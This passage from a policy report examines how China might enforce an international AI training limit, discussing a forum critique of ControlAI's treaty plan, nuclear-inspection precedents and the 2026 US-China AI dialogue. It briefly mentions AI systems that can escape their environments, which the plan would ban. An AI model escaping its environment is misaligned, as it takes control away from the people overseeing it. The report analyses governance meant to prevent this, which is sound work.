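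Neither paper therefore covers the situation China seems to have faced with CFC-11, in which the government wanted to comply and some of its companies did not. Washington could learn from sensors that a data centre in Hangzhou had exceeded the limit, but Beijing and the city government would still have to shut down the run, secure the weights and punish the company.

However, equipment that can detect cheating by a determined state should also detect cheating by a company, and Beijing would get the same readings as Washington. Foreign verification could therefore give Beijing the knowledge it lacked about CFC-11. It would help less when a city protects its AI developer, and it would not make Beijing want to act.

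### The critique of *A Narrow Path*

The treaty plan *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, covers enforcement inside each country in more detail. Its first phase would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years to give researchers time to learn how to build them safely. Countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators could halt training runs, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

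The Effective Altruism Forum post that described the "regional champion" scenario criticized this plan. The plan calls for regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", but the critic objects that no regulator in China's one-party system has that. Under pressure from ministries, cities and companies, a regulator might accept one under-reported training run and then another, until a company was well past the limit.

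One of the critic's examples is Ant Group, the financial company whose share sale the authorities stopped in 2020, days before trading was due to begin. The case shows that regulators follow the Party's priorities, but it also shows that Beijing could stop one of the country's most powerful companies almost overnight, as a limit on training would require it to do.

The critic also has doubts about local officials, the companies and the national government. ControlAI points to the internal boards that check compliance at companies in Western industries such as pharmaceuticals. The critic doubts that such boards would restrain Chinese technology companies, and cites the online retailer Pinduoduo, whose internal oversight bodies were too weak to stop its apps from exploiting security flaws in Android phones to collect data. The national government has something to lose by leaving a treaty today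 because China needs foreign chips and markets, but it would have less to lose if China made its own advanced chips. ControlAI doesn't consider the danger that a country will defect until the second phase of its plan, while the critic thinks the treaty has to deal with it from the start.

In proposing remedies, the critic accepts that the regulator will be political. A treaty could require competence and results that others can check, rather than independence. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects sites under a treaty. The IAEA works with two Chinese bodies, both part of Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the arrangement is effective.

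China's acceptance of nuclear inspections is a useful precedent for letting foreign inspectors onto sensitive sites, but AI would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, and the reactors belong to a few state companies. China is also a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it chooses which civil sites to offer for inspection. An AI agreement on those terms would leave out any site Beijing preferred not to show.

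The critic recommends that the treaty body supply city governments with equipment, training and standard procedures, which diplomats call capacity-building. The treaty body would also see how local offices work while providing this help. This seems sensible, since few city officials today would know how to check an AI training run.

The critic also suggests using the Party, through the committees it already has inside technology companies. Food safety offers some evidence for this, as researchers found that greater involvement of Party members was associated with more transparent regulation. The critic is unsure, however, because tighter central control is hard to reconcile with the idea of an impartial regulator. Party committees might well help against a city that shields its developer, but they would be useless if the leadership in Beijing, to which they answer, decided to break the limit.

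To keep governments in the treaty, the critic would combine trade penalties with rewards, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the wealth that safe AI creates. The post ends by cautioning that the United States and its leading developers may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China is, and that assuming China would cheat may discourage it from negotiating.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

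China and the United States are talking about AI, but not yet about limits on training. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue with another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

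When asked whether these talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing might therefore hesitate to accept inspections that only Washington had asked for.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. A week after the speech, neither government had said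 publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise would be valuable if both sides kept it, but it reveals little about Beijing's control over developers, because a government commands its own army directly and doesn't have to persuade a city to give up a source of tax.

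China promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". These could one day limit what companies may train, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

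The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, still within the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The announced topics do not include how either government would make its own companies comply with an agreement.

Two possible promises would depend on companies to disclose what they have built. If China and the United States agreed on tests that every advanced model must pass before release, Beijing could add them to the review that the Cyberspace Administration of China already carries out, but the tests would miss a model that a company kept for its own use. A channel for reporting AI incidents would depend on companies even more. Beijing can warn Washington about a dangerous system only if the developer has told someone in the government about it. A developer that expected punishment would have reason to keep quiet, as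 would a city that expected to lose its best-known company.
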